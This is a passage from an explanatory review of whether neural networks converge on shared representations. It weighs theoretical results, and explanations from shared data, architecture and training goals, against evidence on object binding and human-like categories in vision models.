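A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a small logit distance does guarantee that the last layers are close to a linear map of each other, provided the representation makes full use of its dimensions. Logit distance compares the log probabilities after subtracting their average over all outputs, so a disagreement about an unlikely answer counts as much as one about a likely answer. In the cat example, the squared logit distance is 10.6 and stays the same when the small probabilities shrink.

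KL divergence limits logit distance only if every probability in both models is at least some τ above zero:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can't have τ above 1/50,000, which makes the factor in brackets at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would show only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300, so in practice a small KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about representations. In the follow-up, small "student" networks trained to imitate a larger "teacher" kept more of the teacher's structure when they were trained on logit distance than when they were trained on KL divergence.

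### Similarity that comes from the training algorithm

These results don't rule out that training favours similar representations, even though the loss doesn't require them. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a proof that this happens in a simplified case. They study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Each network sits between fixed matrices that represent the rest of a larger system. Two networks may have different widths and depths, and each receives its own invertible linear transformation of the same inputs, as if through a different sensor.

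The proof shows that every layer of one network ends up with the same inner products as every layer of the other, up to a constant factor. This is surprising because most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property. The cause is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. Because the steps are noisy and not infinitely small, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

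average loss + η × average squared gradient

where η is the size of the steps. The second term favours solutions for which individual examples would change the weights little.

In the tiny network with w₁ × w₂ = 6, the squared gradient is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12 when both are √6. Networks that start from different positive weights therefore drift towards √6 for both. In a wider layer, the same pressure towards small gradients fixes how much the network stretches each direction, which affects the distances between items.

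None of Huh and colleagues' three pressures contributes here. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they are equally capable and, in that sense, equally simple. The shared representation still depends on the data, but the networks converge on it because of how SGD works. A learner trained by some other method could learn the same task equally well with a different representation.

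Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the result:

- weight decay, the penalty on large weights that engineers commonly add
- training in infinitely small steps without noise, which leaves the solution dependent on the starting weights
- encoding the answers differently for the two networks
- stopping at a point that isn't the best solution
- inputs that each contain features the other lacks
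- solutions so sensitive to small changes in the weights that SGD can't settle on them

The third item matters for comparisons across modalities because vision and language models usually learn to produce different outputs. However, it is a theoretical prediction that researchers haven't yet confirmed in experiments. The proof also assumes that the network's remaining errors are unrelated to its inputs, which is unlikely for a language model. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which introduced the theorem, argues that it is relevant more widely because a linear network approximates any deep nonlinear network with small weights. It is not clear that large trained models have weights that small, and their measured similarity is far from perfect.

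### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure that the information in its summary is also in another learner's summary. They don't compare distances or require a linear map.

Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a gas in a sealed container. Each has a summary Λ that explains how the parts are related. A natural latent is a summary that meets two conditions:

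- Mediation: once the summary is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For the gas, if Alice already knows the temperature, the positions of molecules in one region don't help her predict those in the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the summary. Alice can measure the temperature in either region.

The main theorem is that any summary that satisfies mediation determines any summary that satisfies redundancy, because everything the two parts have in common has to pass through the mediating summary. If the temperature can be worked out from either region, it is something the regions have in common. So even if Bob explains the gas in a completely different way, his explanation still determines the temperature, as long as it accounts for everything that connects the regions.

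Only natural latents provide Alice's guarantee. Bob could use the raw state of X₁ as his summary, because it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's summary is then a function of his only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone. The same is true of X₂, so her summary must satisfy redundancy.

The theorem allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair, and the uncertainty about one result given the other is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can predict the result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

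This gives a better argument for shared boundaries than the three pressures do. An observer can usually tell from either the front or the back half of a cat that the animal is a cat, so the species satisfies redundancy. Any learner that fully explains why such halves go together must have the information that separates cats from dogs, whatever its architecture or goals. The species alone is probably not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't explain why a ginger front half goes with a ginger back half, or a crouching front half with a crouching back half. Colour can be added to the summary because it is visible in both halves, but the exact posture of the tail can't, because it can't be worked out from the head.

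Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts exactly determines the same quantity, and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

The guarantee also requires that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and each have a summary that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. Agreeing on the division is a serious requirement, because it means assuming some shared boundaries in order to derive others. Even when all the premises hold, the information may be hard to find in Bob's summary, as the temperature was in the gear learner's ωT and ω/T. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents directly, since these are the smallest summaries that satisfy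 mediation, but they offer this only as an intuition.

### The conditions for convergence

The theorems support conditional convergence, and they differ in what the learners end up sharing.

| Result | Main conditions | What the learners share |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Contrastive learners, one-to-one sensors, same frequencies of events | Distances between items |
| Roeder and colleagues | Same possible outputs, same width, identical predictions | Last layers, up to a linear map |
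| Ziyin and Chuang | Linear networks, invertible views of the same inputs, same answers, noisy training | Inner products in every layer, up to a constant factor |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Same predictions about two agreed parts, a summary that satisfies mediation and redundancy | The information in the summary |

The theorems require sensors to preserve the distinctions in question. A photograph and a careful caption both distinguish a cat from a lorry, so the theorems give some reason to expect agreement about that distinction, but much less reason to expect agreement about who owns a firm, or about a cat's breed when the caption doesn't mention it.

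The argument requires learners' data to contain the same events in similar proportions. Text and photographs overlap enough to make this plausible for common objects, but both reflect what people choose to record. Training every model on the same human record would meet this requirement, but it would weaken the case that the world causes their similarity.

The condition on predictions is the most demanding because a good average score isn't enough to meet it. Two models could predict ordinary conversations equally well but differ on rare cases, such as the bystander without an account from the opening section. Those cases barely affect the training loss, but they determine the boundary of "person" in each model.

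## Shared data, architecture and goals as rival explanations

Under the conditions in the previous section, the structure of the world would make learners alike. But models can also be alike because engineers gave them the same design and trained them on the same text and tasks. If these causes would have made the models just as similar in a world with different boundaries, the similarity is not evidence that boundaries belong to the world.

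Models are more alike than chance would predict, and by some measures they grow more alike with scale. A factor that stays the same across small and large models could explain the similarity, but it can explain the increase with scale only if it affects large models more.

### Shared data

Separately trained language models were trained on much of the same material. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also trained on Wikipedia and books.

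To test whether such overlap makes models alike, they trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples that both networks received, from none to all, while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture the same. CKA rose steadily with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, even on kinds of data that neither network had trained on. There were a few exceptions among networks that learned to compress and rebuild pictures. Both networks in a pair had the same width throughout, so width bias is unlikely to explain the rise.

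However, the pairs of networks that shared no examples still drew on one collection, such as CIFAR-10, whose ten classes people had chosen. The experiment varied how many examples the networks shared, but not who decided what to record and how to classify it.

That second kind of sharing matters more when researchers compare vision and language models, which have no training examples in common. People choose what both kinds of model learn from, as the photographer and caption writer did in the opening section, so both could learn a boundary that people drew without inferring it from how things behave. Larger models also fit their data more closely, so shared human choices could explain why similarity rises with model size as well as why it exists.

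### Shared architecture

Most large language models are transformers, and so are the vision models in the main comparison by Huh and colleagues. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested how much similarity this shared design produces before any learning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and later to two models with 70 and 72 billion. They compared the models' representations of each problem's last token, and did the same with untrained networks of the same designs. One of their similarity scores is the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours in two models.

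| What Usama and Chang compared | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained networks | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Problems that 0–4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that 10–14 of the 14 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 | |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 | |

They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture, and that models start out similar and training pushes them apart.

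The CKA scores can't support this conclusion because they are uncorrected. The 14 models use between about 1,500 and 5,100 numbers per token. With 800 problems, the formula for random representations gives unrelated models of these widths scores between 0.66 and 0.86, averaging about 0.78 over all pairs. An untrained score of 0.864 is only a little above that. Usama and Chang argue that centring the activations reduces the problem, but the formula already assumes centred data.

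The chance level could also differ between trained and untrained networks. If a few directions dominate each trained layer, so that it behaves as if it had only 200 independent neurons, its chance level would be 200/(800 + 200) = 0.2. Rescaling would then give (0.612 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.52 for the trained networks and (0.864 − 0.78)/0.22 = 0.38 for the untrained ones, so the trained networks would score higher. The figure of 200 is invented, but ruling out such a reversal would require shuffling the problems and recomputing the scores.

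The comparison of hard and easy problems has the same weakness. Each group has only about 200 problems, so the chance level under the formula is roughly 0.87 to 0.96. Both scores are near or below that level.

Neighbour overlap is much better evidence. Two unrelated models would share about 5/799, or 0.6%, of their neighbours, whatever their width. Untrained networks shared 59%, so they do arrange these problems alike. This is probably because the problems come from four tests with different formats. Questions from the same test probably share wording and length, and even random weights can preserve those similarities.

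Similarity among untrained networks doesn't mean that the similarity between trained networks is left over from their architecture. Untrained networks might place questions together because the questions use the same words, and trained networks because the questions are about the same thing. The networks in each group would then agree with one another, but for different reasons. Comparing each question's nearest neighbours in a network before and after training would show how much of the original arrangement survives. Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, which suggests that training creates some of what models share.

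Usama and Chang also report that similarity is concentrated in early processing. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Previous stitching experiments found early layers more interchangeable than late ones, so the direction of the difference is plausible. Its size is less certain, because another comparison in Usama and Chang's paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

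Usama and Chang's first-layer baseline also probably has a simpler explanation than the one they give. This layer, which only looks up a list of numbers for each token, had a CKA of 0.000, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. But uncorrected CKA between unrelated wide representations is high. If every prompt ended with the same token, the layer would give the same list for all 800 problems, and centring would leave nothing to compare.

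Other studies disagree about how much architecture matters, partly because they use different measures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads a whole passage at once, with three models that predict the next token. When measured by CKA, the three were more similar to each other than to FLAN-T5, regardless of which organisation trained them, but mutual kNN did not separate the two groups. Four models are too few to settle how much architecture matters.

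Shared architecture explains why models' representations are similar better than it explains why they become more similar with scale. Small and large transformers have the same basic design, so the design alone would not make the large ones more alike. Width and depth change with scale, but their best-known effect is to raise chance similarity, and the trend in mutual kNN remained after correction for that effect.

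### Shared goals

To separate the effect of tasks from that of data, Li, Vu and colleagues also trained pairs of networks on the same pictures and varied how much their tasks overlapped. Each picture showed a coloured shape and a digit. In the pair with the least overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the next pairs, each network learned two of the three properties (colour, shape and digit), one of which they shared. Finally, both networks learned all three. CKA between the networks rose at each step.

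This fits Huh and colleagues' view that shared tasks make models alike, but the number of classes rose along with the overlap, from 8 or 10 in the first pair to 800 in the last. The later networks therefore also had to keep more information about each picture. The experiment did not include a pair of networks that both learned only the shape, which would have had complete overlap with just eight classes.

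Li, Vu and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how well the amount of overlap predicted CKA. The result was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. The figure for tasks comes from one type of network on one set of pictures, so these results don't show that tasks matter more than data.

Training objectives also matter among much larger models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Models trained to match images with text were the most alike, whatever their architecture. Models trained on images without labels were less alike, but their similarities to other models were the most consistent from one dataset to the next. Architecture and size mattered less than the training objective.

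The comparison can't fully separate the effects of objectives and data, because only the models trained on text as well as pictures had used the largest datasets. But it does cast doubt on the idea that good performance requires one representation. On ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. On datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied pictures contain more clues, such as backgrounds, so models can succeed in more ways.

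Even a shared goal can fail to fully determine a representation, as in the earlier network whose two weights only had to multiply to six. Shi and colleagues analyse a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them with a linear map. They prove that the training procedure determines whether the distances between items match from one run to the next. Two such networks could therefore have matching distances because they were trained by the same procedure.

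### Predicting the effects of actions

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as pushing a block. Predicting consequences might help a model find the world's own boundaries better than naming pictures does, since a block's parts move together whether or not anyone has labelled it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether the goal of prediction makes different models alike.

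One study trained a new transformer, called a predictor, for each of several frozen, pretrained vision networks that had been trained in different ways (four sizes of DINOv2, the image-and-text model SigLIP, MAE and a ResNet). Each predictor learned to forecast its vision network's next output from the network's previous outputs and the actions taken. The study repeated this in five simulated tasks, including moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling rope. It then used mutual kNN to compare each predictor with the one built on the smallest DINOv2, which was the best planner on average.

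During training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more like the DINOv2 predictor in most tasks, while the ResNet predictor remained dissimilar. The vision networks were already somewhat alike, so the predictors might have inherited that similarity. To check this, Li, Ma and colleagues measured similarity among the vision networks' outputs, then among the predictors after one and ten passes through the training data. It was usually lower after one pass than among the outputs, then often rose again by the tenth. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks between those passes, so learning to predict probably caused the rise.

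They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained networks in between. In the maze, the joined predictors reached the goal in 72% to 90% of attempts. In a harder task with a wall, joined DINOv2 and SigLIP predictors succeeded about 63% of the time in either order. When the first three layers came from the MAE predictor, success fell to 2% or zero, although the complete MAE model succeeded 56% of the time.

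This is good evidence that a shared predictive goal can make models more alike even when they start from different visual features. It is weaker evidence about the world, because the predictors also shared an architecture and the same simulated data. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the ResNet's separation to architecture, but the model that used it also planned badly, succeeding in 30% of attempts at the wall task compared with 92% for the best model. It may have stayed apart because it learned the task poorly. Training for up to 50 passes through the data did not bring steady further convergence.

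### What researchers choose to build

Researchers also decide which models are developed far enough to be compared. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, citing what Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can succeed because it suits the available computer chips. Transformers do well partly because graphics processors multiply large tables of numbers quickly. A design that suited other hardware might have produced different representations, but few people would have trained it at a large scale.

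Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like performance. If developers try ten designs and keep the two that best reproduce human labels, those two will probably resemble each other and people more than the ten did, even if a rejected design was better at predicting something people don't care about. Repeating this selection for each generation of models would make similarity rise over time. The effect is hard to measure because published comparisons rarely include rejected designs.

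### Convergent evolution

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies although their ancestors were very different, because both have to swim fast without wasting energy. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on an AI safety forum, claims that different learners likewise arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar data and pressures and have few good solutions to choose from.

The shark's shape is also contingent on having a backbone. Octopuses and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different. Abstractions may likewise depend on features of the learner that nobody has thought to vary. According to the essay, any learner in this universe should benefit from treating an apple as one object, because a few numbers such as position and momentum can then replace some 10²⁵ details. The essay also predicts that aliens of about human size would have categories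 like container, tool and perhaps market. It predicts much better agreement on "chair", "money" or "promise" if the aliens study people or learn from human data.

The essay's best example is image classifiers, which usually agree with people about ordinary photographs. But a small change to a picture of an apple, which looks like noise to a person, can make a classifier label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers took changes that also made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline and snow to turn a cloud into a mountain. Classifiers could therefore learn human-like categories from the same kind of data, but this depended on a particular design feature.

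This is a reason to be wary of similarity scores from ordinary inputs, where the two kinds of classifier might look much the same. It doesn't show that the world lacks natural boundaries. The classifiers that agreed better with people were also harder to fool, as one would expect if the human boundary were the better one.

### Overlapping Umwelten

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* also starts from biology, but puts more weight on differences between learners. A bee sees ultraviolet light but not red, because that helps it find flowers. Sharp vision helps some hunters, but it uses energy and may be too slow for spotting a predator. Victoria Bosch, Rowan Sommers and colleagues argue that each system's senses, body, goals and resources determine what it represents, and that two systems' representations are alike to the extent that these constraints overlap.

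On this view, today's models resemble each other and people because researchers have sampled a small, human-centred group of possible learners. People took the photographs, named the categories and borrowed parts of the architecture from the brain. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since touch, sight and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. They expect such cases to be limited, and explain them by overlapping constraints instead of a single best model of the world.

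Their view predicts systematic differences between kinds of learner, because each kind adapts to its own constraints. On the Platonic view, capable models approach one best representation, so the parts they don't share should mostly be errors that differ from model to model. The results from Koepke and colleagues favour systematic differences, since fine structure was consistent within each of the two modalities but did not match across them.

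Huh and colleagues can accept this, though, since they expect similarity only to the extent that two inputs share information. The Umwelt hypothesis is also easy to fit to any result, because researchers can attribute agreement to overlapping constraints and disagreement to a lack of overlap. To make it testable, they would have to measure the overlap first and then predict the similarity.

### What a representation is about

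Another objection applies even if every capable learner organizes the world identically. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models does not determine what their internal states represent. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. A state in someone's brain might become active when they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in bad light", and the person has not mistaken the horse for a dog. But people do make such mistakes, so causes alone can't determine what a state represents.

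Similarity scores depend only on how systems respond to a set of inputs, so they can't settle how to interpret agreement between two models. Two models that both place a cat near a cat-shaped cushion might agree perfectly, but the score would not show whether both had mistaken the cushion for a cat or both had a category for cat-shaped things.

Some philosophers, such as Ruth Millikan, answer Fodor by tying content to function. On this view, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal deal with dogs, so a response to a horse is an error. Language models did not evolve, so this answer is hard to apply to them. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to come from learning and feedback. Landau and Keren favour it, and recommend studying what later parts of a network do with a state instead of only comparing how states are arranged.

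In a similar test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's representations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from a model's representation, only 1.5% of its answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. However, the classifier had found little shared information to remove. The method is still useful, and would be more informative if applied to a category such as "person".

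Landau and Keren's objection is strong against the claim that models are recovering reality itself, but weaker against the modest claim that models learn similar statistics, which Landau and Keren accept. For AI safety, researchers usually need to know whether a model will treat a horse in bad light as a dog, and they can test that without settling what the model's state means.

### How a defender of natural abstractions would reply

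A reader commenting on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the most direct reply to the view that shared pressures explain the similarity. The reader argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that nearly every learner faces them. The reader added that if learners had to share more than this to agree, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The reader also expected learners with different senses to share many abstractions, but guessed that the human concept of "good" is not one of them.

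The comparison with evolution can also support the view that convergence is evidence of observer-independent abstractions. Dolphins and sharks evolved similar shapes because of how water flows around a moving body, so their similarity is evidence about water. Likewise, a pressure that leads different learners to the same boundary may do so because the boundary exists independently of them.

A defender could make a similar point about data. People photograph whole cats because a cat moves and eats as a unit. If human choices reflect the structure of the world, models that learn from those choices learn about the world indirectly.

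This is convincing for cats and lorries, which people in very different societies pick out. It is less convincing for firms, whose boundaries depend on laws and customs. In both cases the evidence would come mainly from agreement among people, and models trained on human data would add little.

### How to separate the causes

To find out what each cause contributes, researchers would have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

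| Cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who or what recorded it, such as photographers or unattended cameras | Architecture, objective, training method |
| Architecture | Transformers, convolutional networks and other designs of equal ability | Data, objective, training method |
| Goal | What the network has to predict | Data, architecture, training method |
| The world | The rules that generate the data | Architecture, objective, training method |

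Raugel and colleagues trained separate models on ordinary photographs, satellite images and images of cells, and all three became more like the brain. Shared human photographs can't explain that result. But people also chose what the satellites and microscopes recorded, and the models shared an architecture and an objective.

The last row gives the most direct test of whether the world itself explains the convergence. Researchers could train world models in two simulations that look the same but follow different rules. In one, a block's two halves would always move together, and in the other they would move separately. If models from different simulations arranged the same test pictures as similarly as models from the same simulation did, the similarity would have to come from the pictures, the architecture or the training. If models from the same simulation were more alike, even with different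 architectures, the rules of that simulation would explain the extra similarity.

Each comparison would also need an untrained version of every network and a score corrected for chance. Researchers would have to repeat it at several model scales, because a cause might explain why small models are similar without explaining why similarity grows with scale. The controlled experiments by Li, Vu and colleagues used small networks, since training many large ones from scratch is very expensive. Claims about convergence depend most on the largest models, which are the hardest to test this way.

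## Whether models divide the world into objects, categories and agents as people do

Two models can represent the same photographs similarly and still divide them into different objects. If a model represents a photograph of a cat on a cushion as a single list of numbers, comparing that list with another model's doesn't reveal where either model separates the cat from the cushion. To test for shared boundaries, researchers need to examine which parts of a scene a model treats as one object, which items it puts in one category, and what it treats as an agent. They can test the first two against people's judgements fairly directly. Evidence on animacy, the distinction between living or acting things and everything else, is a less direct guide to what a model treats as an agent.

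### Which parts of a picture belong to one object

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and represents each with its own list of numbers. Cognitive scientists use the term "object binding" for grouping features into whole objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether networks do this without a component designed for it. They trained a probe to judge whether two patches belong to the same object, using ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. The best probe multiplied the two patches' lists, x and y:

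score = σ(xᵀWy + b)

W is a learned table of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying works better than adding. For example, if patches of one cat contain 1 and patches of a second cat contain −1, the product is 1 for two patches of the same cat and −1 for patches of different cats. The sums are 2 or −2 for the same cat and 0 for different cats, so no single cutoff separates the two cases.

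Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table's last column gives the share of this baseline's errors that each trained probe removed.

| Network | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% |
| Trained on image labels | 84.2% | 42% |
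| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% |

The kind of training mattered more than model size, and the largest DINOv2 did slightly worse than the second largest. DINOv2 trains without labels, so its training data didn't mark where objects end, but the probe learned from outlines drawn by people.

The probe could also tell apart objects of the same category. In a test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the two cars, but later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. When Li, Salehi and colleagues shuffled the binding information among the patches, the network outlined individual objects less accurately (average overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35% to 28%) and its training loss rose. This suggests that the network uses the information, although they don't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

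A comparison of models can miss binding altogether if it uses the wrong part of the network. A red square with a blue circle has the same four features as a red circle with a blue square. If the two scenes are equally likely, a model that records only the features still lacks one bit of information about which objects are there. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define the binding information in a representation Z as

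I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O is the set of objects in the scene and H is uncertainty in bits. They found that the summary token, a single list that a vision transformer produces for the whole picture, held less than half of this information. The lists for all the patches together held nearly all of it. Two models with similar summary tokens could therefore differ a lot in how well they keep track of which features belong to which object.

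### Nearby patches and similar objects

Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe can score well just by linking patches that are close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer changes with the distance d between two patches of one object, and fitted

P(same object) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

On COCO photographs, the probability that a pair of DINOv3 patches was judged "same object" fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was 5.5 patches, so the part of this probability that depends on distance halves about every four patches. On ADE20K, accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest.

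Singal interprets the constant c, about 0.43, as a weaker form of binding that doesn't depend on distance and reflects an object's class. The figure is hard to interpret by itself, because the probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs and would output 0.5 if it had no useful information. Pairs of different objects provide better evidence. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling two objects apart if they belonged to the same class, and patch similarity explained less than half of this gap. The probe also grouped parts such as a handle with the whole mug, as people would.

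Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, controlled for both category and position. They compared pairs of patches from one zebra with pairs from two zebras in the same picture, and matched the pairs for distance and direction. Their score was the probability that a same-zebra pair ranks above a different-zebra pair, so 0.5 is chance. Without the matching, distance alone scored 0.79 on same-category pairs. With it, the similarity of the patches' representations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks.

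The networks still separated the animals, but mainly through attention, the step in which each patch collects information from other patches. The best attention-related measures scored 0.62 to 0.81. In selected parts of a network, patches of the same object tended to collect information from the same region of the picture, even when they looked different. When Sabri and colleagues pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own region. When they moved one copy, its region moved with it and the other copy's region barely changed.

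Similarity scores are harder to use as evidence about boundaries because the lists being compared in these networks contain little easily visible information about which of two zebras a patch belongs to. Two models could therefore share boundaries that the scores don't reflect. MAE, for example, had the weakest binding in the study by Li, Salehi and colleagues but the highest attention score of the eight networks on Sabri and colleagues' held-out test photographs.

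Networks also use some of the same visual cues as people. Gestalt psychologists observed that people tend to see pieces of a continuous outline as one object. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, gave vision transformers pictures of two identical blobs and then scrambled the patches to break the outlines. Probes told the two blobs apart better when the outlines were intact, but still did much better than chance when they were broken, so continuity adds to other cues such as nearness.

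### Comparing the boundaries with people's judgements

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) showed 72 students photographs with two dots on them and asked whether the dots were on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a small classifier for each of nine networks on about 30,000 similar examples and tested it on the 1,020 cases the students had seen.

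The classifier for DINOv3 was right 91.9% of the time, the one for MAE 80.7%, and those for transformers trained on image labels about 71% to 72%. The label-trained networks may have scored low partly because Adeli and colleagues used the last layer, whereas Li, Salehi and colleagues found that binding in their label-trained network was strongest about 40% of the way through.

Reaction times allow a finer comparison than answers alone, because two systems can give the same answers but find different cases difficult. The students answered fastest when the dots were close together on the same object and more slowly when they were far apart on it. Predictions from DINOv3 followed this pattern. The decline in binding with distance that Singal found may therefore partly resemble human perception, although in people distance slowed the judgement. Across the nine networks, the more similar a network's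 patches were within objects than between them, the better it predicted reaction times, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Even the best network remained below the noise ceiling.

To test whether this structure matters, Adeli and colleagues trained four label-trained networks further, so that the similarities between their patches matched those in DINOv3. The networks' accuracy on the dots rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, and they predicted reaction times better. This is good evidence that the similarities between a network's patches affect how closely its objects match people's, and that these similarities depend on training.

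All these tests use outlines that people drew as the correct answers. They show whether models agree with people about objects, but not whether a learner that had never seen human labels would divide the world into the same objects.

### Objects as things that move together

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others found that infants divide the world into units that move as a whole. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define objects without relying on names or categories. By this definition, a plate and the food on it are one object because they move together, while a napkin lying on the plate is another. A logo is part of its bottle, and a fixed shelf isn't an object, although segmentation models often outline both.

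They trained a network called SpelkeNet on internet videos to predict how each part of a picture would move. They then applied "virtual pokes" to a still picture by telling the network that one point had moved, and asked it to fill in the rest. For each pixel u, they calculated

s(u) = average over pokes of ⟨f, E(u)⟩

where ⟨f, E(u)⟩ is the inner product of f, the movement of the poked point, and E(u), the predicted movement of pixel u. If someone pokes the cat's head two units to the right, and the network predicts that its back moves 1.5 units to the right and the cushion doesn't move, the back scores 3 and the cushion scores 0. Pixels above a cutoff count as part of the object.

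On a benchmark of about 500 pictures with objects defined in this way, SpelkeNet, which learned without labelled outlines, outperformed DINO and also SAM, a segmentation model trained with them. This is some of the more direct evidence that a learner can find objects from how the world behaves, although the videos it learned from still reflect what people choose to film, and people decided which outlines belonged in the benchmark.

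Movement also doesn't always settle what counts as a single object. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it. Venkatesh and colleagues average over many predicted outcomes, so whether the hand counts as a separate object depends on how often it moves alone in those predictions and on the cutoff. A learner interested in gloves might reasonably choose a different cutoff from one interested in people.

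### Which things people consider similar

Objects have edges in space, but researchers have to infer the edges of a category from which things people treat as alike. The THINGS dataset covers 1,854 kinds of object, such as cats, tables and candelabras. In its odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three different kinds of object and picks the one that differs most from the others. To get a model's choice, researchers find the two pictures whose representations are most similar and pick the remaining one. If the model represents a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (2, 1) and a lorry as (−2, 0), as in the lists used earlier, its choice is the lorry.

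*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel et al., 2022) used 1.46 million of these human choices to compare vision models. Random choices would agree with people a third of the time. People don't always agree, so even the best possible predictions would match only about 67% of their choices. For example, the odd one out is obvious in "cat, dog, candelabra" but not in "knife, table, candelabra".

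A model's accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet was almost unrelated to its agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). Agreement depended little on a model's architecture or number of parameters, and much more on its training objective and data. Models trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied sets of labelled pictures, agreed with people considerably more. This is evidence against the idea that size alone leads networks to share human categories. More training data could still help, although it may also give models more human descriptions to learn from.

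Some of the disagreement between models and people came from how the models weight information, rather than from missing information. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map from each model's representation to people's choices, which substantially improved agreement on new pictures and on two other sets of human judgements. The models' representations matched people's well for food and animals, but less well for concepts related to sports or royalty. One explanation is that what makes something royal depends on customs that a picture may not show.

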